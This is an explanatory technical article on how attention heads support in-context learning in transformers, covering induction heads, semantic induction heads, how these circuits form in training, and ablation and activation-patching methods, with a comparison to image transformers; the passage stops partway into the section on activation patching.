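# Attention-head circuits for in-context learning in language and image transformers

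## Background: attention heads, in-context learning and image transformers

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to do a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, a reasonably capable language model given the prompt "Greece : Athens, Italy : Rome, Japan :" will continue with "Tokyo". The prompt doesn't name the task, but its two examples indicate that "Japan" should be followed by its capital rather than, say, its currency or the rest of a sentence.

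Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made in-context learning widely known with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. They typically put between 10 and 100 worked examples in the prompt, followed by one unanswered query. On TriviaQA, a trivia test, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns the task on the spot or recognises one from its training. For capitals, recognition is the more natural explanation, because "Tokyo" appears nowhere in the prompt. The fact must already be in the weights, and the examples only show which fact to give. Other tasks pair unfamiliar items with arbitrary labels, so the answer has to come from the prompt.

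GPT-3, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. Researchers have traced part of in-context learning in these models to attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in the input to another. Most of that work used text. It is harder to say how much of it holds for transformers that take images, partly because a finding can hold in several senses.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

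A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, which keep one vector per position. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In the example, the prediction "Tokyo" comes from the vector at the last colon.

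Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream and treated it as a channel through which all the layers communicate, since it does no processing of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, write it out as a sum. In slightly shorter notation:

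$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( a_k + m_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, $m_k$ is what its MLP adds, and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. For a fixed input it mostly multiplies everything by a constant, so the sum survives.)

The attention term $a_k$ is also a sum, with one term per head. Textbooks usually say that the model concatenates the results of a layer's heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs. Pythia 6.9B, an open language model, has 32 layers and 1,024 heads in total, so the vector that produces its answer is a sum of 1,057 terms: the embedding, 32 MLP outputs and 1,024 head outputs.

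Because each head's output is one term in a sum, it makes sense to study heads individually. A researcher can delete a head's output (ablation) or replace it with the same head's output from another input (activation patching), and see how the answer changes. The terms' effects are not independent, however, because later layers take the total as input. Deleting an early head's output therefore also changes what many later heads and MLPs add.

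### What one attention head computes

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ at the point where a head reads it. The head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, often of only 64 or 128 numbers: a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. To update position $i$, it compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ that it can read from:

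$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The softmax makes the weights $A_{ij}$ positive and makes them sum to 1 over $j$, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, to get back to the width of the residual stream:

$$\text{head}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \left(W_O W_V\right) x_j$$

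In a language model, $j$ runs only over position $i$ and the positions before it, because the model must not use the words it has to predict.

The right-hand side has two parts. The query-key part, which uses only $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determines which positions the head attends to. The output-value part, the product $W_O W_V$, determines what the head outputs from those positions. Training could change either part without changing the other.

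The example prompt shows why attention weights alone are not enough to tell what a head does. Suppose that at the last colon a head puts a weight of 0.45 on "Athens", 0.45 on "Rome" and the remaining 0.1 elsewhere. If its output-value part copies the identity of whatever token it reads, the head raises the scores of "Athens" and "Rome", which are both wrong. If the output-value part instead extracts what the two vectors have in common, such as that each is the capital of the country just before it, the head pushes the model towards the right kind of answer, even though the attention weights are the same. Real heads do attend in this way. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in GPT-J, an open language model, the heads with the largest causal effect on few-shot answers attend most strongly to the output token of each example, which in the country task means the capitals.

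By the time a head in a middle layer reads the vector at "Athens", earlier heads may also have added information to the token's embedding, such as that "Greece" came shortly before. Heads can build on each other in this way. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

Attention heads are the obvious place to look for in-context learning because they are the only part of a standard transformer that moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model without attention can only predict the next token from the current one, so at best it learns which pairs are common, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Whatever the examples contribute to the answer at the last colon therefore has to pass through attention heads. MLPs may also contribute to the answer. Barez and colleagues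 note that MLPs often retrieve stored facts, and they may well be where the model recalls that Japan's capital is Tokyo.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers have used the term "in-context learning" for two quantities. The more familiar one is few-shot accuracy, the share of test queries that a model answers correctly after a few worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured it on 19 language tasks, using 100 prompts per task, each with ten worked examples and one query.

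The other quantity needs no tasks. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Loss tends to fall as a text goes on, because the model has more to go by. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, took the size of this fall as their measure, comparing the 500th token of a text with the 50th and averaging over many texts. They admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. The 500th is near the end of a 512-token input, and by the 50th a text has usually made plain what language it is in and what sort of document it is. Yin and Steinhardt renamed the measure the token-loss difference and reversed the subtraction, so that higher is better:

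$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

For example, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/20 at position 50 and 1/12 at position 500 would have a token-loss difference of $\ln(20/12)$, or about 0.51.

Olsson and colleagues knew of both conceptions of in-context learning and chose to measure the loss because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks. They expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average, but the correlation need not hold for any particular part of a model. Much of the fall in loss over an ordinary document presumably comes from recurring names, phrases and topics, and few documents contain a run of worked examples. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from 12 language models, the heads that mattered most for few-shot accuracy differed from those that mattered most for the token-loss difference, at least in models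 above roughly 345 million parameters. A finding about one measure is therefore weak evidence about the other, even when both are called "in-context learning".

### How a vision transformer differs

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied a standard transformer to images with as few changes as they could. Their vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, the image patches, and treats each one as a token. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels with image patches $P$ pixels on a side gives

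$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

tokens, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-by-16 image patches gives 196. Each of these holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), which a learned matrix converts into a vector of the residual stream's width. The model adds a learned position embedding to tell the squares apart. It also puts one extra token at the front, the class or CLS token, which starts with no image content and gathers it through attention. To classify the image, the model uses only the final vector of this token.

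Image transformers have the same layers, heads and residual sum as text transformers. The "Large" version has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in all, the same number as the language model Pythia 1.4B. Image transformers differ in their input, which positions their heads can attend to, and their output.

Text tokens come from a fixed list, so two occurrences of "Athens" start from the same embedding. Image patches are continuous, and Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *Prisma* that no standard dictionary of them exists. Two patches that show the same cat's ear will almost never have the same pixel values. "Find the earlier occurrence of the current token" therefore has a clear meaning for text, but applying it to images requires first deciding how similar two patches must be to count as the same.

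In a vision transformer, the sum over $j$ covers every position, so every square can affect every other from the first layer on. In the capitals prompt, by contrast, the vectors at "Greece : Athens" cannot depend on "Japan", which comes later. An image also has no natural reading order, so taking "the previous token" to mean the square to the left would only be a convention. The position embeddings initially hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, and the model has to learn from data which squares are neighbours.

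Finally, vision transformers have no next token to predict. *Vision Transformers* (2022), a survey, explains that the design uses only the encoder of the original transformer because the aim is a good representation of the image. To measure what a head contributes, researchers therefore use the score of a class, or the similarity between the image's final vector and some other vector, instead of the logit of the next word. The token-loss difference has no counterpart, since an image has no early and late tokens. Few-shot accuracy can still be measured, but only in models whose input has room for worked examples.

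### Four settings with images

Only some models that take images work like a plain vision transformer, and only some do in-context learning. The research covers four settings.

- Sequences of images and labels. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight pairs of a handwritten character and its label, followed by a query character to label. Each whole image becomes a single token and the model reads from left to right, so the arrangement stays close to text.

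- Image inpainting with an example grid. Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting*, gave a model a two-by-two grid with an example input and its output in the top row (a photograph and its outline, for instance), a new input at the bottom left and a blank at the bottom right. The model, which had learned to fill holes in 88,645 figures from computer-vision papers and in ordinary photographs, does the task by filling the blank.

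- Image encoders. These are vision transformers that turn one image into a representation, either to classify it or, as in CLIP, to match it with text that describes it. Their usual input contains no worked examples, so researchers can look in them for heads and circuits with a definite job but not for in-context learning in the few-shot sense.

- Vision-language models. These take images and text and answer in text, and most of them join an image encoder to an existing language model, although some train a single transformer on both from the start. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, set such models the capitals task with examples in text ("Greece : Athens") and with examples in which an image takes the place of the country's name.

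### A method, a mechanism or the same heads

A claim that the findings on text transfer to images can mean any of the following:

1. A method transfers. A technique from work on language models, such as activation patching, also gives usable results on a model that takes images.
2. A mechanism transfers. The image model carries out the same computation, for instance matching the current item with an earlier one and copying what followed, whichever heads do it.
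3. A particular set of heads transfers. The very same heads do the job for text and for images.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Activation patching needs only a network with activations to replace, so it can succeed in a model that solves the task in a completely different way. In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) searched the inpainting model for task vectors, which are activations that encode the task and can stand in for the examples. Earlier work on text had searched only at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The inpainting model does not process its input in sequence, so they had to search over many heads and several regions of the grid at once. They found activations that could replace the examples. This shows that the method transfers with changes, but not whether the inpainting model's heads arrive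 at the task in the same way as a language model's.

Evidence that two models use the same mechanism does not show that the same heads implement it. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where separately trained models come to use the same algorithm, from strong universality, where their internal representations also converge, and they find much better support for the weak form. It makes little sense to ask whether two separately trained models use "the same head", since head 5 of layer 10 in one has no special relation to the head with that number in the other. The question does make sense within a vision-language model, or between such a model and the language model that its developers started from. Even there, one group of heads could run the algorithm on text and another on images. A head that is active on both could also do different work on each, because its query-key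 part may pick out different things to read.

Luo and colleagues took a task vector from text examples and inserted it while the model was processing an image query. The model often gave the right answer, so it can use an encoding of the task that came from text when it handles image queries. But the vector was the entire output of a layer at one position, which combines what every head and MLP up to that layer had added. The experiment therefore doesn't show which heads put the task there, or whether image examples would go through the same ones.

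## Induction heads: what weights, attention patterns and training curves show

If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely next word. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in the training data, so a stored table of common pairs can't account for it. The behaviour requires two heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, and worked out from the weights how they operate.

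### The circuit on a short sequence

A model reading the sequence S A B C A, where S is a start marker, should predict B at the second A. Here $e_A$ denotes the embedding of A. Apart from information about position, the vector at each token initially holds only that token's embedding, so the vector at B doesn't indicate that A came before it.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before. It copies the identity of the token there, but writes it into different directions of the residual stream from those that hold the current token's own embedding. If $P$ stands for this head's output-value matrix $W_O W_V$, the vectors now contain:

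| Position | Token | Own embedding | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | $e_S$ | $P e_S$ (S can only attend to itself) |
| 1 | A | $e_A$ | $P e_S$ |
| 2 | B | $e_B$ | $P e_A$ |
| 3 | C | $e_C$ | $P e_B$ |
| 4 | A | $e_A$ | $P e_C$ |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 4, its query matrix reads the token's own embedding, so the query represents "A". Its key matrix reads the added part, so the key at each position represents the previous token. The query therefore matches only the key at position 2. If a match scores 4 after scaling and a mismatch scores 0, the softmax puts a weight of $e^4/(e^4+4)$, or about 0.93, on position 2.

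The value matrix reads the own-embedding part again, which at position 2 is $e_B$, and the head's output raises the logit of B. The head attends to position 2 because the vector there records that A came before, and it copies B because the same vector contains B's embedding. If the current token has not occurred before, no key matches. Elhage and colleagues observed that the heads then attend mostly to the start marker and add very little.

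### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the keys are computed directly from the embeddings. The next token should be B after the sequence A B C A, and C after A C B A. In both sequences the last A produces the same query, and B and C produce the same keys, so a head gives B the same score whether or not B followed A. Information about position helps only if the pair always occurs at the same distance. To attend to "the token that came after A", the head needs a key that depends on two neighbouring tokens, which an earlier head has to combine.

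Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer attention-only model can predict the next token using only skip-trigrams and statistics about which token follows which. A skip-trigram is a fixed association of the form "if X occurred earlier and the current token is Y, make Z more likely". Ten of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mostly copied earlier tokens, but only where the training statistics made the copied token plausible. Some of this copying resembles induction. For example, the tokeniser stores " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works because the weights already link these particular tokens, so it would fail for a name made of random tokens.

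### Composition through keys

A head can make use of an earlier head's output in its queries, its keys or its values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. The induction circuit above depends on K-composition. Substituting the previous-token head's output into the induction head's key gives the important term in its attention score from position $i$ to position $j$:

$$e_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, P\, e_{j-1}$$

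$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are weight matrices of the induction head, and $P$ is the matrix of the previous-token head. The vector $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token, and $e_{j-1}$ is the embedding of the token before position $j$. The matrices between the two embeddings multiply to give a single matrix that compares two tokens. If this matrix gives high values whenever the tokens are the same, the pair of heads will find repeats of any token.

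Matching and copying can be checked without running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the comparison matrix and of the matrix that maps the token a head reads to the logits it changes. Roughly, positive eigenvalues indicate that tokens match themselves in the first matrix and that the head copies in the second. All the induction heads in their two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices. This was a real test because the researchers had picked out these heads for reading heavily from the previous-token head, which alone gave no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. They acknowledge that it is not a proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens.

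The actual circuit was also slightly more complicated than the example. Elhage and colleagues first published a diagram that showed the induction heads reading from only one first-layer head. They later found a bug in the software behind the diagram, and the corrected version shows two of the induction heads also reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well simple attention rules explain heads in two-layer models. Scherlis replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and compared the resulting loss with the loss when the head was removed. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference between removing the head and leaving it intact. For the induction head, attending only to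 the start marker and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row (A B C … A B, then C) recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution remained unexplained, even in such a small model.

### The induction score

Reading weights in this way becomes much harder once a model has MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying).

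The induction score, or prefix-matching score, measures the attention part only. For a sequence of $n$ random tokens shown twice, with $A_{ij}$ the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, it is

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

When a block of $n$ random tokens is repeated, each token from the second copy onward also appears $n$ positions earlier, and an induction head should attend to the position just after that earlier occurrence. Olsson and colleagues used four copies of a block of 25 random tokens, with a start marker, and averaged over ten such sequences. Random tokens prevent a head from attending to the right token just because it is a plausible continuation, as a head often could in ordinary text.

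Take the sequence K R M T K R M T, and suppose that a head attends as follows during the second copy:

| Current position | Expected target | Attention to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (K) | 2 (R) | 0.9 |
| 6 (R) | 3 (M) | 0.8 |
| 7 (M) | 4 (T) | 0.7 |
| 8 (T) | 5 (K) | 0.6 |

Its induction score is the average, 0.75. A pure previous-token head would score 0 here, since it never attends to the expected target. A head that spread its attention evenly over every token it could read would score about 0.16. That score is this high only because the sequence is short, and it falls to about 0.03 when 25 tokens are shown twice. Real heads score anywhere between the extremes, so researchers have to choose a cut-off, although Olsson and colleagues report a clear group of heads far above chance.

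### What a high score leaves open

The induction score doesn't measure what a head does with the token it attends to. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high induction scores and negative copying scores, which means they attend to the right token but make it less likely. The toy head above could be one of these. The two scores can differ even among heads that do copy. One head in a model with 13 billion parameters had an induction score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20 (on a scale from -1 to 1), perhaps because later layers process its output further. A head can also attend strongly to a position where its value vector is close to zero, and so move almost no information. Elhage and colleagues account for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector.

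A high score doesn't show how the head finds its target either. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position back to the current token. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends there. This is composition through queries, and it needs no previous-token head. Both mechanisms would produce the same attention pattern on repeated random tokens.

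Random repeats are an unusual input because they give a head only repetition to use, whereas natural text also offers grammar, meaning and topic. The head with the copying score of 0.20 took part in translation. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, the head attended from each word to the translation of the *next* word in an earlier version. Another head with a high induction score handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same two categories.

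Olsson and colleagues describe these heads as following a looser rule: find something similar to the current item, and predict something similar to what came next. They suggest that exact copying may be the special case in which the similar thing is identical. If so, the looser rule is the more promising one to look for in image models, where exact matches are rare. But the researchers selected a few example heads from one large model and could not work out the underlying circuits.

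### The bump in the training loss

The best-known evidence on induction heads comes from observing them form during training. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 language models, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, several changes occurred in the same short period, typically between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models.

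The token-loss difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. Heads with high induction scores appeared in the same period. The loss curve also showed a small bump, where the loss temporarily fell faster. A loss curve averages over thousands of predictions of every kind, so only a widespread change is visible in it. The one-layer model showed no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much from a longer context.

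Predictions on individual words changed as would be expected from induction heads. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". A more general improvement would not by itself explain why they got worse here.

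More than 75% of the final token-loss difference arose in this period, but Olsson and colleagues give several reasons for caution about attributing about that much of it to induction heads. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, so events that look simultaneous may not have been. The models may also have learned something more general then, such as how to combine heads across layers, which would let induction heads and other useful circuits form together. And the mechanism may change later in training even though the token-loss difference stays flat.

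Oddly, after the bump, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the range this measure covers. The measure is therefore a poor test of whether large models do some further kind of in-context learning that small ones can't.

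### Six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads, including the looser kind, are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They offered six arguments and graded how well each supports the claim for different models. The table gives their grades for the strong version, that induction heads account for the *majority* of in-context learning as measured by the token-loss difference.

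| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the ability appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing when the heads can form shifts the ability too | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads removes the ability | strong, causal | medium, causal | no data |
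| Some induction heads do more abstract tasks | – | – | plausibility |
| The known mechanism ought to help | weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | analogy |

The second argument deals with the worry about timing. As Barez and colleagues point out, seeing the circuit and the ability appear together does not show that one caused the other, so Olsson and colleagues intervened on the formation of the circuit. They trained models with a "smeared key", in which each head can mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

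$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that the head learns in training, and $\sigma$ maps it into the range from 0 to 1. The change gives a one-layer model something it otherwise lacks, a key that depends on the preceding token. If induction heads drive the jump in the token-loss difference, one-layer models should now show the jump and deeper models might show it sooner, and both happened. If induction were only one of several major causes, part of the jump might have come early and the rest at the usual time. This is good evidence that prefix matching is *sufficient* for the jump in small models. In large models, which have room for many other circuits, it may explain only part of the jump.

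For the third argument, the researchers removed heads one at a time from the small models by setting their outputs to zero. They kept all attention patterns fixed at their intact-model values, so that removing a head could not change where later heads attended. In the attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads, from the start of the bump to the end of training. Without MLPs, the logits are nearly a sum of contributions from individual heads, so removing one head is a fair measure of its contribution. MLPs can combine the outputs of several heads, which makes this measure less reliable, so the evidence for models with MLPs received a lower grade.

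In the same experiment, removing most of the *other* heads increased the token-loss difference. A model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the context, so it can appear better at in-context learning. The token-loss difference can therefore rise or fall without a matching change in the model's ability to learn from context.

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models. Later work has often cited the claim without these ratings. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models because the compute required grows faster than model size. Other researchers ran ablations on large models and found that few-shot accuracy depended more on function-vector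 heads than on induction heads.

### Heads that respond to relations

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that do more than copy. They used InternLM2-1.8B, an open language model with 384 heads, and 1,000 scientific abstracts annotated with relations between the things mentioned, such as "part of" or "used for". If a text says that a pen is for writing, a semantic induction head attends to "pen" and raises the score of "writing".

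To find such heads, the researchers first selected cases in which a head attended to the first item of a related pair at least 2.2 times as strongly as to anything else. They then calculated how much the head's output-value circuit raised the score of each token that had already appeared in the text, and what share of the total increase went to the second item. For pairs of a subject and its verb, or a verb and its object, this share came close to 0.3 in some heads, but it stayed below 0.1 when the researchers replaced the second item with an arbitrary token. They also tested seven relations between entities, replacing the entities with single capital letters so that the relation had to come from the text rather than from prior knowledge, such as what pens are normally for. Each of these relations involved between 5 and 15 heads.

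Despite the name, these heads need not be induction heads in the sense used so far. They are defined by what they output when they attend to a certain word, not by how they come to attend there, so the definition doesn't require an earlier occurrence of the current token.

Ren and colleagues also trained a 20-layer model and tested it during training for three levels of in-context learning. The model's loss fell over the course of a text from the start of training. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the model began to answer few-shot questions in the right format, for instance with a digit, though often the wrong one. Correct answers came after about 4 billion tokens. At around that point, some heads' relation scores started to rise, while some heads' copying scores began to fall. The researchers suggest that plain copying can interfere once a task requires more than repeating a label.

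The difference between this gradual start and the sudden jump that Olsson and colleagues saw probably comes from how each study measured in-context learning. Ren and colleagues compared later tokens with the first 50, whereas Olsson and colleagues started their comparison at the 50th. Olsson and colleagues also noted that before the bump, models' predictions already improve over roughly the first 50 tokens and then stop improving. Models can therefore learn to use short contexts early in training without affecting Olsson and colleagues' measure.

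The only evidence that semantic induction heads *cause* few-shot learning is that the two develop at about the same time. Ren and colleagues did not remove the heads, and some relation scores rose from the start of training, well before the model could do the tasks. Much else also changes in a model between 1 and 4 billion training tokens.

### When a token has several successors

The basic rule doesn't determine the prediction when different tokens have followed A. Suppose the text contains A B, then A B again, then A C, and now ends in A. A head that attends equally to all three successors gives B twice as much weight as C. A head that attends most to the latest successor favors C, and one that attends most to the earliest favors B.

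Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found all three preferences in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times. Head 1 of layer 15 attended mostly to the latest repetition, head 6 to the first, and head 4 about equally to all of them. Head 7 was like head 4 but also attended to the words around each match. When they scrambled the word order of the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. All four heads pass the usual test for induction heads, so a high induction score is not enough to predict what a head will do in even slightly more complicated text.

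Theorists call a head that weights successors by how often they have occurred a statistical induction head. Attention alone can produce the two-to-one weighting in the example. But the model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them, so to predict B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, it needs the logarithms of those proportions. A head's output is a weighted average of its inputs and can't take a logarithm. An MLP in a later layer could approximate one, which is a reason to expect MLPs to matter when a model has to track frequencies accurately.

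Saanum and Schulz only observed attention, but Saanum, Demircan and colleagues tested what the heads contribute (*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, 2025). They built long sequences by shuffling together a few orderings of the same random tokens, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The token after c is a in "b c a" but b in "c b a", so to predict it, a model has to work out which ordering it is in. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to do this from the context.

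The researchers then set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero and, as a control, did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen other heads. Without the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse, though still better than chance. Removing the random heads made little difference, which rules out the possibility that removing any group of heads that large would do the same damage. This is much better evidence than attention patterns that induction heads matter for the task. However, the task closely resembles the one the researchers used to pick the heads, since both consist of repeated random tokens, so the result is little evidence about few-shot translation or question answering.

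Some induction heads, mostly in later layers, were more flexible and learned over the course of the sequence to attend to successors from the right ordering. The more rigid heads were in earlier layers. The same division appeared in ordinary sentences. After a text about seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and a bridge in San Francisco, one flexible head attended from the last "San" more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a rigid head divided its attention about equally between them.

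The flexible heads seem to depend on other heads that carry information about several preceding tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a head in layer 13 attends one token back and looks like an ordinary previous-token head. After it was removed, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but its attention hardly distinguished the ones from the right ordering. The removed head therefore carried more than the identity of the previous token, and at least one other part of the model must have been supplying that identity.

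### How the circuit forms

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived an explanation, for a simplified case, of why a sudden change follows a long period without one. Each sequence in their data contains items and labels, all random vectors, and then repeats one of the items, whose label the model has to give. The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs, which are unnecessary for this task. They also stored each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the residual stream, so that the signals could not interfere with each other.

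With vectors of length $D$, the items, labels and positions need $28D^2$ weights, or over 100,000 for $D = 64$. Muşat and colleagues proved that during training these weights vary in only 19 independent ways, whatever the value of $D$. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the entire data distribution, and that the data have no preferred direction. Rotating all the items, for example, then leaves the problem unchanged, so the training updates have no preferred direction either. This rules out nearly every pattern of weights except multiples of a few fixed matrices.

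In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers ended up large, and they correspond to the parts of the induction circuit. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches, and the third makes the model output that label. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the circuit still formed, slightly faster than before, so its formation did not depend on the other 16. They also proved that the three always emerge in a fixed order and that the time until the circuit forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the number of pairs makes it take about four times as long.

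These results are exact, but they come from a very simple problem in which induction helps on every sequence. In natural text, induction competes with everything else a model has to learn. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies language data and reports that when the heads emerge has no simple relationship with the final loss, so forming them earlier is not always better.

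Larger models can also form the circuit in more than one way. A transformer with three layers and one head per layer can form it in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) varied the starting weights and recorded which version formed. The version in layers 2 and 3 formed when its own weights started out large, but the other two also depended on weights outside their own circuits. For example, larger starting weights for the version in layers 2 and 3 seemed to help the version in layers 1 and 2, possibly by holding back the version in layers 1 and 3, which competes with both. In language models, the circuit often has several heads in each role. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a small model in which two previous-token heads, two induction heads and a head that attends to the current token work together.

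The set of induction heads also changes during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) identified the induction heads at ten points in the training of three language models with about a billion parameters each. Of the heads that were in either the set at the time the circuit formed or the final set, only about a third were in both. In one of the models, OLMoE, the two strongest heads at formation attended to the induction target 165 and 156 times as selectively as the baseline, but by the end of training these figures had fallen to 3 and 1. Tracing the finished model's induction heads back through training therefore misses some of the heads that performed induction when the ability first appeared.

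## How ablation and activation patching test what a head does

Researchers use ablation and activation patching to test whether a model's answer depends on a head, which attention patterns and training curves alone can't show. The results depend on what replaces the head's original output, the choice of inputs and the scoring method, so two careful experiments on the same head can produce conflicting results.

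### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Researchers ablate a head by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Resampling ablation uses the head's output on a different input.

Suppose a head writes along a single direction, with strength 4 when the task in the prompt is to name capitals and 6 when it is to name languages. Zero ablation sets the strength to 0, although the later layers always received at least 4 from this head in training. This removes the information about the task, but also a constant amount that the later layers may rely on, so either loss could explain worse answers. Mean ablation sets the strength to 5, which also never occurs in training but is much closer to normal. Resampling sets it to 4 or 6,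 which both occur in training, but the value may not match the rest of the run.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice and suspected that this kind of dependence on a constant was the cause. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, warns that zero ablation inherently takes a model outside its normal range. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, generally preferred resampling, but on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, their search recovered the right circuit perfectly with zeros and did poorly with resampled values.

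### Activation patching in both directions

Ablating a head can make the model's answer worse if the head carries any information the model needs, even that the text is in English. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching over ablation in most situations because it lets the researcher choose which piece of information to test. Patching requires a pair of inputs that differ only in that piece.

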